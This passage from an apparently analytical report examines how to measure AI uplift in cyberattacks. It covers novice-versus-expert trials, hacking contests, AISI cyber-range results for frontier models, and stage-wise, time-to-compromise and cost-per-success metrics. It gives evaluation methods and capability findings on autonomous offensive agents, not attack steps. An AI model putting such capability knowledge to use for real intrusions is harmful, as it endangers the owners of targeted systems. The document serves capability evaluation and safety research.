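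Both groups scored near the minimum on RAND's harder chains. Scores that low would hide a difference in skill between the groups, so those chains could not show whether AI narrows the gap.

A related problem affects studies that sort people by their scores. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight simple offensive tasks, using either code written by mid-2025 language models or only the internet. Those with the code got about 0.88 of a step further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which compared the groups task by task and then combined the results, showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant. Among participants who worked in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of their gap to the top performers.

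Part of this apparently strong levelling could be regression to the mean, the tendency of people with unusually low or high scores to score closer to the average next time. If people's scores in the two settings have a correlation of 0.5, half the gap between initially weak and strong performers disappears on the second measurement even if the code is useless. The risk arises if the researchers rank people by the same scores they use to measure the gain. A separate skills test beforehand would avoid it.

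### Novices and experts in reverse engineering

The clearest experimental evidence of levelling comes from reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 novices and 24 experts. Each person worked on two challenges and had help from a language model on one of them, chosen at random. Participants could read each program's code but not run it, and they wrote up their solutions so that the researchers could judge how well they had understood the program.

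With the model, the novices' rate of comprehension rose by about 98% and matched the experts', which barely changed. The model did help in some ways, such as letting people recognise standard algorithms up to 2.4 times faster. But according to a summary by EURECOM, one of the institutions behind the study, participants followed false leads from the model in about 20% of sessions and then spent up to twice as long looking for flaws that did not exist. Experts were among those most affected, because their knowledge didn't protect them from confident false reports and they had more to lose by following one.

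Participants who consulted the model when they first saw a piece of code understood 63% more than those who asked late or repeatedly. This is a correlation, and people who ask early may differ in other ways, but it suggests that part of the skill in using AI is knowing when to ask.

Basque and colleagues recruited mainly through personal and professional contacts to make sure that participants had already used language models for reverse engineering. Even the novices, who were new to the field, therefore had experience with AI. The study suggests that AI can make up for missing security knowledge in people who know how to use it, but it does not show what would happen with people who lack both skills.

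The study also measured how well people understood programs, which is only one part of breaking into a system, and two challenges are too few to represent even that part. It ran in 2024 and 2025, when the models were much weaker. Participants got help through features such as summarising and renaming code, which an expert may find less useful than an agent that tests its own ideas.

### Skill in using AI

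Results from the live hacking contest run by Tang and colleagues suggest that AI amplifies an operator's skill in using AI. They measured this expertise by asking participants how many security challenges they had solved with AI, and divided each participant's conversations with the contest's assistant into episodes, one per task. Participants with high AI expertise succeeded in 62% of their episodes, compared with 27% for those with low AI expertise.

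Tang and colleagues found a possible explanation in the logs. The high-expertise group used recognised prompting strategies in 66% of cases, compared with 23% for the low-expertise group. The AI also made errors more often for people with little AI experience (42%) than for experts (17%). Of the errors caused by the models' safeguards, 91% occurred in the logs of AI novices, one of whom had asked outright for a person's social security number. If refusals were as uneven in RAND's trial, they would have held back the novices more than the technical participants and hidden some of the AI's levelling effect.

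The weakest teams tended to give the agent the whole challenge repeatedly, hoping for a better answer. This worked in 13% of cases, below even the novices' average of 27%. Repetition usually helps when an agent succeeds some of the time, but these participants stayed in the same conversation, so mistakes from one attempt carried over to the next.

The paper also reports results for different combinations of the two skills.

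| Security knowledge | Skill in using AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 85% completed at most one challenge |
| Low | High | 91% completed more than one |
| Intermediate or high | Low | 2 of 3 people completed at most one |
| High | High | Generally the highest scores |

At face value, the table suggests that skill in using AI can make up for weak security knowledge better than the reverse, but the groups are small, with only three people in the third row, and their sizes don't add up. The paper says 64% of the second group reached intermediate or high scores, and a group that yields both 64% and 91% must have at least 11 people. The 85% in the first row requires at least 13. Together that makes at least 24 people with low security knowledge, but the paper counts only 22.

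A more basic limitation of the 62% and 27% figures is that they compare only people who were using AI. If the same people would have succeeded in 45% and 10% of episodes without it, AI added 17 points for both groups and did not amplify the advantage of expertise. The measure of AI expertise makes this plausible, because anyone who has solved many security challenges with AI also has experience with security challenges. Episodes also differ between people, since participants chose which tasks to bring to the assistant and how to divide them up.

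Security knowledge still seemed to matter on the hardest challenges. The challenge designer read six of the conversation logs and judged that knowledgeable players helped the assistant by sharing their hypotheses and the relevant results, while less knowledgeable players kept pursuing a mistaken idea. One participant with no experience in any area of the contest completed several challenges by asking the assistant to explain things, and finished second among the complete beginners. This participant struggled mainly with knowing what to ask, which suggests that skill in using AI depends partly on security knowledge.

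Even experienced participants seldom used much judgement on individual steps. After the assistant suggested a command, participants took a median of 23 seconds to return the output, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggested commands. Any advantage the experts had probably came from how they framed the task and what they told the assistant, not from checking its commands.

### Why expertise supports weaker claims than AI access

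Evaluators can randomly assign access to AI, but not expertise. In RAND's trial, random assignment within the novice and technical groups meant that participants with and without AI otherwise differed only by chance, so comparing their results gives an estimate of AI's effect in each group. But novices and technical participants also differ in motivation, education, practice with AI and probably much else, and any of these differences could explain why one group gained more.

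The trial can therefore support the claim that AI helped novices more than technical participants, if the difference is larger than chance would produce, but not the claim that their lack of security knowledge was the reason. The first claim may be enough for a government that wants to know which groups an AI model would make more dangerous. A company that plans to train its staff needs to know whether security knowledge caused the difference, because a novice who takes a course doesn't acquire everything else that distinguishes an expert.

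Basque et al. and Tang et al. both relied on participants to report their own expertise. People who overrate themselves end up in the expert group, which blurs the difference between the groups and could make AI seem to narrow the skill gap more than it does. In the live contest, eight of the study's ten highest-scoring participants had attended two or fewer earlier contests, so years of competing would have been a poor substitute for a direct test of knowledge.

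### The NeuroGrid contest

Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, ran a much larger comparison in November 2025. Its NeuroGrid contest lasted 72 hours and had 36 challenges. The company's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight with 958 teams that used no AI. The table shows how many times better the AI teams did than the others.

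| Teams compared | Solve rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

AI seems to narrow the gap in solve rates between weaker and stronger teams, because its advantage shrinks towards the top. The best human-only team solved 36 challenges, compared with 32 for the best AI team. However, the top teams gained the most speed, so AI seems to widen the gap there. Hack The Box concludes that AI makes elite teams much faster but not much more capable.

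The contest can't show whether AI narrows or widens skill gaps between operators, because teams chose which division to enter. Teams in the AI division had to bring a working agent, so they may have been more experienced or more committed than the average human-only team. More than half of the human-only teams that attempted a challenge completed none, compared with about a quarter of the AI teams. Among teams that completed at least one, the AI teams solved only 1.7 times the share of challenges that human-only teams did (27% versus 16%).

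The company also based its tiers on the contest's results, so a team's tier reflects its agent as well as its people. A mediocre team with an excellent agent could finish in the top 5%. If the ranking combined both divisions, teams in the same tier would necessarily have similar totals, which would shrink the advantage in solve rate. If it ranked each division separately, the top 5% of AI teams would be only six teams. Either way, the best human-only teams were close to the maximum of 36, which limited how far any AI team could exceed them.

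The solve-rate figures average the ratio of AI-team to human-only solve rates across challenges, so a challenge that very few human-only teams solved can have a large effect. Suppose 40% of AI teams solve one challenge and 1% solve another, compared with 20% and 0.1% of human-only teams. The ratios of 2 and 10 average 6, although AI teams solve only about twice as many challenges overall. The human-only rate is likely to be lowest when weak teams are included, so this method may exaggerate the AI advantage among all teams, and therefore the apparent levelling.

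Accounts of the speed advantage also differ. Hack The Box compares median times on each challenge and finds that AI teams were 1.4 times as fast overall. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were slightly slower on average across all the teams that solved something. TechIntelPro's *Hack The Box AI Boosts Cybersecurity Productivity 3-4x* reports that lower-ranked AI teams were sometimes 12.5% slower, and attributes this to unproductive loops that the operators failed to stop. The slowdown would be evidence of amplification if weak operators caused the loops, but weak agents may have caused them.

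Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the answer. Its report recommends investing in training, both in security and in directing agents, and that advice is easier to sell if skilled people benefit more from AI. This is no reason to reject the data, but independent researchers would need each team's results to check how much of the pattern depends on the tiers.

### Agents instead of chatbots

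To test whether expertise still matters, researchers would give the same agent to people with different levels of skill and also run it alone. AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 contains no such trial, and RAND's re-test with Claude Code did not put novices in charge of the agent. The case for the third hypothesis therefore depends on what agents can do alone.

That case is strongest for skill in using AI. The students in the live contest had access to the same Claude models as the autonomous agents, but the best agent beat all but one of the human teams. Tang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to people writing poor prompts and leaving out context, whereas an agent writes its own prompts and collects the context itself. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) finds that, on every benchmark it covers, running a model inside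 agent software instead of by itself improves results more than moving to the next generation of model. If the software does what a skilled chatbot user used to do, the advantage of 62% over 27% may largely disappear.

Money may also replace some expertise, since the agents UK AISI tested got further with more computation, which a novice can buy as easily as an expert can.

The few studies of people working with agents are too small to show how the operator's expertise changes the result. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one newcomer to hacking contests who used an agent framework called CAI, and compared their performance with scores from a national contest whose players had no agents. The study suggests that the framework helped the newcomer think about strategy early on. But the newcomer was an experienced IT professional, and a study of one person can't show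 whether someone with more or less skill would have gained as much.

There is also some evidence that people's contribution still matters. In July 2026, AISI described how its engineers used AI models and coding agents to look for configuration errors in its own cloud systems. Methods that required more human work, either to build an automated test or to direct the agent during the search, gave more conclusive results. The exercise had no control group and does not separate expertise from effort, since a novice who spent the same time might have done as well. The engineers also knew the system they were testing, an advantage an outside attacker would lack.

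The operator's security knowledge will probably stop mattering first on targets that the agent solves on every run. It could still matter on targets that are too hard for the agent alone, or where someone has to recognise a false report of success. A trial therefore needs targets that the agent sometimes or always fails, because novices and experts who leave the agent alone will get the same results on targets it always solves.

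## Contributions at each stage of an intrusion

An operator may matter at only one point in an intrusion, such as when the agent gets stuck. A success rate for whole runs doesn't show where that point is. To find it, evaluators can divide the intrusion into stages and measure how often each party completes each one.

A Google DeepMind study by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, draws on the two best-known ways of dividing an intrusion. Lockheed Martin's kill chain has seven stages in order: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. MITRE ATT&CK catalogues behaviour seen in real attacks by the attacker's immediate goal, such as gaining initial access or taking data out. Attackers can pursue these goals in different orders and return to earlier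 ones.

Neither list can be used for scoring as is, because software must be able to check the outcome of each scored stage. An evaluator would normally choose a few checkpoints that every successful run must pass in the same order. Operators often act at points like these, as the people behind GTG-1002 did when they approved the move to exploitation.

### Multiplying the stages

Suppose a successful run has to enter the network, move through it to a protected area, and then reach its objective. The overall success rate is the product of three conditional probabilities:

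success = P(enter) × P(move, given entry) × P(reach the objective, given movement)

The invented stage rates below give the four success rates of the running example.

| | Entry | Movement | Objective | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Human alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Agent alone | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Team | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

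In 100 runs, the agent alone enters every time, gets through the movement stage 80 times and reaches the objective 40 times. For the team, the counts are 100, 75 and 60. The operator raises the success rate at the last stage from 0.50 to 0.80 but lowers it at the movement stage from 0.80 to 0.75. The overall gain of 0.20 doesn't show these separate effects. If the operator left the agent alone until the last stage, and the stage rates stayed the same, the team's overall success rate would rise from 0.60 to 1.00 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64.

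The team has a synergy of 0.20 over the whole run, but it doesn't outperform the stronger of the human and the agent at any single stage. Its advantage comes from dividing the work so that the agent handles the early stages and the human handles the late ones, where each is strong.

### Adding up contributions with logarithms

How much of the operator's 0.20 is credited to each stage depends on the order in which an analyst switches the stages from the agent's rates to the team's. Switching the last stage first raises success by 0.24, and switching the middle stage then lowers it by 0.04. If the middle stage goes first, success falls by 0.025, and the last stage then adds 0.225. The analyst could average over the orders, as the Shapley value does, but ratios are the same in any order. The operator multiplies the agent's success by 1.5, which is the product of the stage ratios, 1.00 × 0.94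 × 1.60. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum of stage contributions.

| Stage | Operator's effect on the agent | Logarithm | Agent's effect on the human | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | × 1.00 | 0 | × 2.00 | 0.69 |
| Movement | × 0.94 | −0.06 | × 1.50 | 0.41 |
| Objective | × 1.60 | 0.47 | × 1.00 | 0 |
| **Whole run** | **× 1.50** | **0.41** | **× 3.00** | **1.10** |

The AI agent helps the human operator only in the first two stages, and the operator helps the agent only in the last. The agent's early help resembles the result of RAND's trial, in which novices gained most on the early questions.

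The interaction on the ratio scale, 0.38, also factors by stage into 1.00 × 0.94 × 0.40. Almost all of it comes from the last stage, where the operator quadruples the success rate of conventional tooling but can't quadruple the agent's, which is already 0.50.

The method fails when a party never passes a stage, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and there is no data on that party's performance at later stages. This happened on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* cautions that the model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. The failure therefore shows little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. If an operator had got the model past the IT sections, the attempt would have produced the first data on the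 later sections, but there would have been no agent-alone rate to compare it with.

### Why runs that reach a stage are not alike

Random assignment makes the conditions comparable at the start of an intrusion. But each condition loses some runs before the last stage, and the lost runs may differ between conditions. For example, if an operator helps an agent get through the middle stage on difficult targets, that condition will have more runs against difficult targets in the last stage.

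Suppose half of 100 targets are easy and half are hard, and that any run that reaches the last stage succeeds there 80% of the time on easy targets and 20% on hard ones, with or without an operator. The agent alone reaches the last stage on all 50 easy targets and 10 hard ones, and succeeds on 42, a last-stage success rate of 70%. The agent and operator together reach it on all 100 and succeed on 50, a rate of 50%. The eight extra successes come from the operator's help at the middle stage, which brings 40 more hard targets to the last stage. The operator has no effect at the last stage itself, but appears to do harm there because the added hard targets lower the success rate.

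The stage rates in the running example could also mislead in the opposite direction. In the version below, a run that reaches the last stage always succeeds against 60 of the targets and always fails against the other 40.

| | 60 targets that fall at the last stage | 40 that never do | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone reaches the last stage | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Agent alone succeeds | 40 | 0 | 40 |
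| Team reaches the last stage | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Team succeeds | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The totals give the same stage rates as before, but here the operator contributes only at the middle stage. The operator gets every winnable target through that stage and gives up on most of the hopeless ones. This slightly lowers the success rate at the middle stage and raises it by 0.30 at the last stage, where the operator adds nothing.

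That case is extreme, and a further assumption can rule it out. If the operator never saves a run that the agent alone would have lost at the middle stage, then the agent alone would have reached the last stage on all 75 of the team's surviving runs, plus five others. Depending on how many of those five succeed, the agent's last-stage success rate on the same 75 runs is between 0.47 and 0.53. The operator then adds between 0.27 and 0.33 at the last stage, close to the simple difference of 0.30. The assumption can't be tested using full runs, though, and an operator whose job is to rescue stuck agents will often violate it.

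Two runs on the same target can reach the last stage in different states. In one, the agent may have most of its budget left and good notes on the network, while in the other it has an hour left and is mistaken about where the data is. If the operator's early advice produced the better notes, a higher success rate at the last stage is partly a delayed effect of that advice.

### Starting from the same saved state

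Evaluators can fix this by saving the state of a target just before a stage and starting every condition from copies of it, with the same access, notes and remaining budget. They can also branch a single run this way to test one hint, but comparing conditions at a stage requires enough saved states to represent the targets. If both conditions started at the last stage on all 100 targets in the table above, the agent and the team would each succeed on 60, which would correctly show that the operator adds nothing at that stage.

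Multiplying the success rates measured from saved states doesn't give the success rate of a full run. In that example, the agent's 0.80 at the middle stage times 0.60 gives 0.48, but its full runs succeed at a rate of 0.40. The evaluator therefore needs full runs to measure total success, and saved states to compare the parties at one stage.

Saved states are also less realistic. A person who starts at the last stage hasn't seen the earlier ones and has to learn the network from someone else's notes. An agent can load a long record in seconds, so the handover may set back the human and the team more than the agent alone. A saved state may also lack the alerts that the earlier stages would have raised on a defended network. If the states come from the agent's own runs, they leave out every target where the agent failed earlier, and an operator might have helped most on those targets. An evaluator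 can build states for them by hand, but these states may give the parties access that nobody would have gained in a real run.

AISI recently ran a test of this kind by accident, when a configuration error gave models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended, although they had no login credentials. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the test, which used a hardened simulated company network with no deliberately planted route in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* says that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

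The results therefore describe the later stages of the intrusion. If a model starting outside the network reached those stages in only 30% of attempts, its overall success rate would be at most 30%, however well it did afterwards. AISI plans to test one starting position outside the network and one inside. Dividing the success rate from outside by the rate from inside would roughly estimate how often a model gets in, provided the inside position resembles those that models reach on their own.

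Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI thinks a human steering the agent might improve the results, but that it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. From this starting position, an operator could hardly raise the success rate of either Astra model. To make a difference, the operator would have to help at the entry stage or work with a weaker agent such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

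### Bottlenecks in DeepMind's framework

Rodriguez and colleagues examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that traditionally demand the most time, effort or knowledge. To find them, they used records of past breaches and experts' estimates of how demanding each stage is relative to the others. They argue that the main danger from AI is that it could drastically reduce what these stages demand of attackers.

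An agent that speeds up a stage attackers already find easy changes little, even if it does all the work at that stage. In the running example, making the agent perfect at the middle stage would raise its success rate from 0.40 to 0.50, while making it perfect at the last stage would raise it to 0.80.

To test the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished challenges and allowed it up to 30 commands for each. It solved 11, including 4 of the 28 medium challenges and 1 of the 12 hard ones. The scores are long out of date, but the lower success rate on harder challenges is still instructive.

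| Skill | Success rate | Solved, if each challenge counts once |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security (such as avoiding detection) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

The counts in the last column are inferred from the percentages and the total of 11 solves. By those counts, one more success would have doubled the rate for reconnaissance. Challenges may also be harder for some skills than for others, so a low rate doesn't establish that the model was worse at that stage of an attack.

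Each challenge is separate and has its own starting point, which avoids the selection problem. However, multiplying the four rates doesn't give the chance of completing an attack, because the challenges aren't successive parts of the same one. The framework calls for comparing the AI's completion time with that of people and non-AI tools, but the published solve rates cover only the model. They can suggest where an operator might be needed, but they don't show that an operator would do better there.

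Cybench, a benchmark released in 2024, consists of complete capture-the-flag tasks. In an optional guided mode, the agent works through a series of subtasks leading to the flag, so evaluators can give credit for partial progress. However, the agent also learns from each subtask what to look for next, so guided runs measure how well it performs with a plan it did not have to make.

The guidance is like a set of instructions from an operator who writes them all in advance and never reads the agent's reports. Under the working rule for "alone", these runs count as agent-alone, though the agent received advice specific to each target. Comparing them with unguided runs would estimate how much a good plan adds. AutoPenBench's operator instead chose each sub-task after reading the agent's last report, so adding runs with that kind of operator to the comparison could separate the value of a plan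 from the value of adjusting it.

### The Last Ones

The longest chain with published results for many models is AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones. In the April 2026 tests, Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts in May and also completed the seven-step Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With ten attempts each, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance.

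Few of the April runs ended near the average of 22 steps. Three completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, not much further than Opus 4.6 got. To rescue those seven runs, an operator would have had to help somewhere in the second half of the chain, but the average doesn't show at which step.

Small differences at each step add up over 32 steps. If all the steps were equally hard, a model that finishes 30% of the time would pass each step 96.3% of the time, and one that finishes 60% of the time would pass each step 98.4% of the time. An operator could therefore double the completion rate with a barely noticeable improvement at every step, or with a single hint at a step where half the runs fail.

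The same arithmetic may explain part of an older gap between people and agents. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) describes a Hack The Box contest in which autonomous AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges. They matched 403 human teams on simple one-step problems but fell far behind on the final multi-step ones. An agent that passes 95% of steps would complete only 19% of 32-step chains, even if no step were harder than the easy challenges. The multi-step challenges may also have contained harder steps. Because no teams combined people and agents, the contest can't show whether a human operator would have closed the gap.

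The published results for The Last Ones are all for agents alone, and for people AISI gives only an estimated time of 20 hours.

### Whether step counts measure progress

Counting completed steps is useful when almost no run finishes, because it distinguishes an agent that stops at step 3 from one that stops at step 25. Treating every step as equal is harder to justify. If an operator gets an agent past one difficult step and the agent then completes ten easy ones, the operator appears to add 11 steps. If the difficult step is the last, the same help appears to add only one.

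The Mythos Preview results suggest that the early steps on The Last Ones are easier than the later ones. If all the steps were equally hard, a model with a 30% completion rate would stop after about 12 steps on average in the runs it failed. Mythos Preview averaged about 18 in its failed runs, although seven runs are too few to be sure.

The choice of unit also matters. McFadyen and colleagues score the same range by nine milestones, each covering several steps, so a run can complete more steps without gaining a milestone. Weighting each step by how long it takes a skilled person would better reflect difficulty for people, but not for agents. An agent may take minutes on a step that is slow for a person and get stuck on one that a person does immediately. An operator is most useful when the agent gets stuck on a step like that.

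A better report gives the share of runs in each condition that reach each milestone. Readers can then calculate the stage rates and see where the operator's and agent's runs diverge. This requires a known route, which The Last Ones has because AISI built the chain. Zero Energy has no planted route, so successful runs may share only their start and end. Evaluators can still define broad checkpoints on such a range, such as control of a specific part of the network, but a run that bypasses one would count as failing a stage it didn't need to pass.

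## Time to compromise and cost per success

When agents solve nearly every target, a fast, cheap agent and a slow, expensive one have nearly the same success rate. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), a study of agents that search for security flaws, reports two set-ups that each solved all ten tasks, one for $8.58 in total and the other for $17.00. A human operator could not have raised either success rate but might have changed the time or cost.

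One response is to measure an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes with a stated probability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Calculating a horizon requires tasks that the model sometimes fails, so AISI limits each run to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate one.

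The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a similar study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals. The best models had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people roughly three hours, but the agent's own time could be much shorter or longer. Neither study measures what an operator adds, because that requires timing the runs themselves.

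### Three clocks

Wall-clock time runs from the start of an attempt to the compromise, and limits how long defenders have to respond. Operator attention time is the time a person spends directing the agent or checking its work. Agent compute time is the total working time of all copies of the agent. Running several copies in parallel can shorten wall-clock time but use more compute. An operator who approves every step can lengthen wall-clock time while spending only a few minutes of attention.

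A short intervention can also end a long delay. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that sometimes paused during long sessions until the operator sent the message "continue". The operator could send it in seconds, but the wall-clock time also included the agent's wait.

Attention is the hardest of the three to measure. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) recorded when professionals were typing and found that this active time did not correlate with success. Some participants started automated scans and came back later for the results. Typing time also excludes reading and thinking, which may be most of what an operator does.

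### Where the measure came from

In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) defined time to compromise as the time an attacker needs to gain a given level of privilege on part of a system. They wanted to estimate how much a set of security improvements had reduced the risk to an industrial control system.

Their model covers three situations. An attacker who already has a working exploit for a known flaw needs eight hours on average. One who knows of a flaw but has no exploit needs an average of 5.8 days for each attempt to find or write one. If neither route works, the attacker has to wait for a new flaw or discover one, which takes about 21 days for an expert and 193 for a novice.

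Skill has no effect on the eight hours, but it changes how likely the attacker is to have an exploit ready. In the model, the chance for a component with ten known flaws is 38% for an expert and 5% for a novice. An agent that supplied the missing exploits would therefore save novices more time than experts.

McQueen and colleagues acknowledged that reliable data were scarce and chose eight hours "somewhat arbitrarily". One source was an experiment in which pairs of non-professional attackers took about four hours. The researchers could not tell whether this was each pair's combined time or each person's time, so the effort might have been four person-hours or eight.

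Later data also cast doubt on the model's third situation, which assumes that new flaws appear at a constant rate. *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* analysed intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. A constant rate fitted the time to first intrusion significantly worse than a Pareto distribution, in which a few systems go uncompromised for a very long time. The average therefore depends heavily on those few long times, which an evaluator who stops every run after eight hours never observes.

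### Runs that never succeed

Averaging only the successful runs avoids the problem of missing times, but it can make a helpful agent look harmful. Suppose people attempt each of 100 targets once alone and once with the agent, with a limit of eight hours per run. Alone, they solve 20 easy targets in two hours each. With the agent, they solve those 20 in one hour each and another 40 in six hours each. The average time among successes rises from 2 hours to 4.3, although the agent halved the time on every target people had solved alone.

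Medical researchers call the same problem truncation by death. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* describes a hypothetical trial in which knee surgery affects who survives. Comparing survivors' pain a year later would be misleading, because the survivors in the two groups would no longer be alike. The speed ratios from RAND's trial have this weakness, since they cover only people who completed a challenge.

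One remedy is to compare times only on runs that would succeed under either condition. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* calls the equivalent group of patients "always survivors" and explains that identifying the effect on them requires untestable assumptions. Evaluators of agents have an advantage because they can repeat runs. If nearly every run on a target succeeds under both conditions, the times on that target are comparable. Saturated challenges are therefore useful for measuring speed, though they can't show what happens on harder ones.

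An evaluator can include failed runs by treating them as censored, meaning that their time to compromise is known only to exceed the eight-hour limit. A survival curve uses this partial information to plot the share of targets not yet compromised at each moment. The restricted mean time is the average time to compromise, counting each run that reaches the limit as eight hours. *Restricted mean survival time* (Royston and Parmar, 2013) proposes this measure for clinical trials and describes it as the area under the survival curve up to the chosen cut-off.

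The table adds an agent that works alone and solves 40 targets in one hour each.

| | Human alone | Agent alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet compromised after 1 hour | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| After 2 hours | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| After 6 hours | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| After 8 hours | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average time among successes | 2.0 hours | 1.0 hour | 4.3 hours |
| Restricted mean time | 6.8 hours | 5.2 hours | 5.8 hours |

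For the team, the restricted mean is (20 × 1 + 40 × 6 + 40 × 8)/100 = 5.8 hours. Giving people the agent therefore saves an average of one hour per target, although the team looks slower when only successful runs are counted.

The agent alone has the shortest restricted mean even though the team succeeds more often, because the agent's successes come early. If the time limit were 12 hours and nobody succeeded after hour eight, the team would be ahead, at 7.4 hours against 7.6. The evaluator should therefore choose the time limit before the trial, based on how long a real attacker would have. A single ratio of speeds can't describe curves that cross like this. *Statistical Issues and Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Clinical Trials* makes the same objection to the hazard ratio, the usual measure of relative speed in medicine.

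Some runs stop early for reasons unrelated to the target, such as an outage at the model's provider. The Kaplan–Meier method handles these by dividing the successes at each moment by the number of runs still in progress. If one of ten runs stops after an hour and another succeeds an hour later, the estimated share of runs yet to succeed falls by a ninth. The method assumes that the stopped run would have gone like the others, which is reasonable after an outage but not when an operator gives up because the run looks hopeless.

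### Detection and lockout

Defenders can end a run by detecting the intruder and shutting off access. Statisticians call this a competing event, because it prevents the compromise from occurring. Treating it as ordinary censoring makes attackers look more successful than they are. Suppose defenders lock out 50 of 100 runs in the first hour, 25 of the other 50 succeed in the second hour, and the rest reach the time limit. The success rate is 25%. A Kaplan–Meier estimate with the lockouts censored would be 50%, because the method assumes the locked-out runs would have succeeded as often as the rest.

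The evaluator should count a locked-out run as the full time limit in the restricted mean. If the evaluator stopped the clock at the lockout instead, an agent that defenders caught within five minutes would appear fast.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested an attacking agent in 60-minute sessions with and without AI defenders. On a network of six machines, the attacker captured its first flag after 29 minutes with no defenders, and after 38 or 53 minutes with a defender on one machine, depending on the defender's model. When defenders covered every machine, the attacker captured no flags. More time would probably not have helped, because the defenders had closed off every way in. Some of the researchers work for a company that sells cyber ranges, so independent tests would be useful.

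An operator may slow an agent down and still improve its chances by helping it avoid detection. To show this, an evaluator should report, at each point in time, the share of runs in which the agent has compromised the target and the share in which it has been locked out. On an undefended range, the operator's caution would appear only as a delay.

### Cost per success

Cost per success is the cost of a run divided by its probability of success. Suppose an agent run costs $10 and the operator works for one hour at $60. With the success rates of the running example, the costs are:

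| | Cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | $60 | 0.20 | $300 |
| Agent alone | $10 | 0.40 | $25 |
| Team | $70 | 0.60 | $117 |

The team's $117 per success is an average, and the successes added by the operator cost more. Adding the operator to the agent costs $60 and raises the success rate by 0.20, or $300 per added success. Adding the agent to an operator who would be working anyway costs $10 and raises the rate by 0.40, or $25 per added success.

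Cost per success needs to include spending on failed runs, which often cost more than successful ones because the agent keeps trying. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, ran general coding agents on 104 web security challenges. With GPT-5.5, an agent solved 96 of them in each of two passes. A solved challenge cost $0.44 on average and a failed one $3.47, so the eight failures accounted for 40% of the spending. The cost per success was $0.72, about two-thirds more than the average cost of a successful run.

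Cost per success also depends on when the evaluator stops a run. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), agents tried to reproduce known flaws in the Linux kernel. In one of two settings, the slowest success took about two hours, but the longest failure took five. A one-hour limit would have cut the longest failures short and lost only two successes in that setting and none in the other.

A more expensive run can still cost less per success. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) reports that, on a simulated network, a newer version of PentestGPT made 18% more model calls than the systems it was compared with but compromised four machines instead of two. It therefore compromised about 1.7 times as many machines per call.

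### An operator or a second run

The agent's owner could spend the money on a second run instead of an operator. If the two runs are independent and the second starts only after a failure, the second costs an average of $6 and adds 0.24 to the success rate. That is $25 per added success, compared with $300 for the operator.

Real runs are less independent than that. With the older GPT-5, the agent that Dhakal and colleagues tested solved 70 challenges in each pass and 81 in at least one. If every challenge had been equally hard, the second pass would have added about 23 successes. It added only 11 because the agent tended to fail on the same challenges. If a second run in the running example added only half as many successes as independence implies, each added success would cost about $50, still far less than with the operator.

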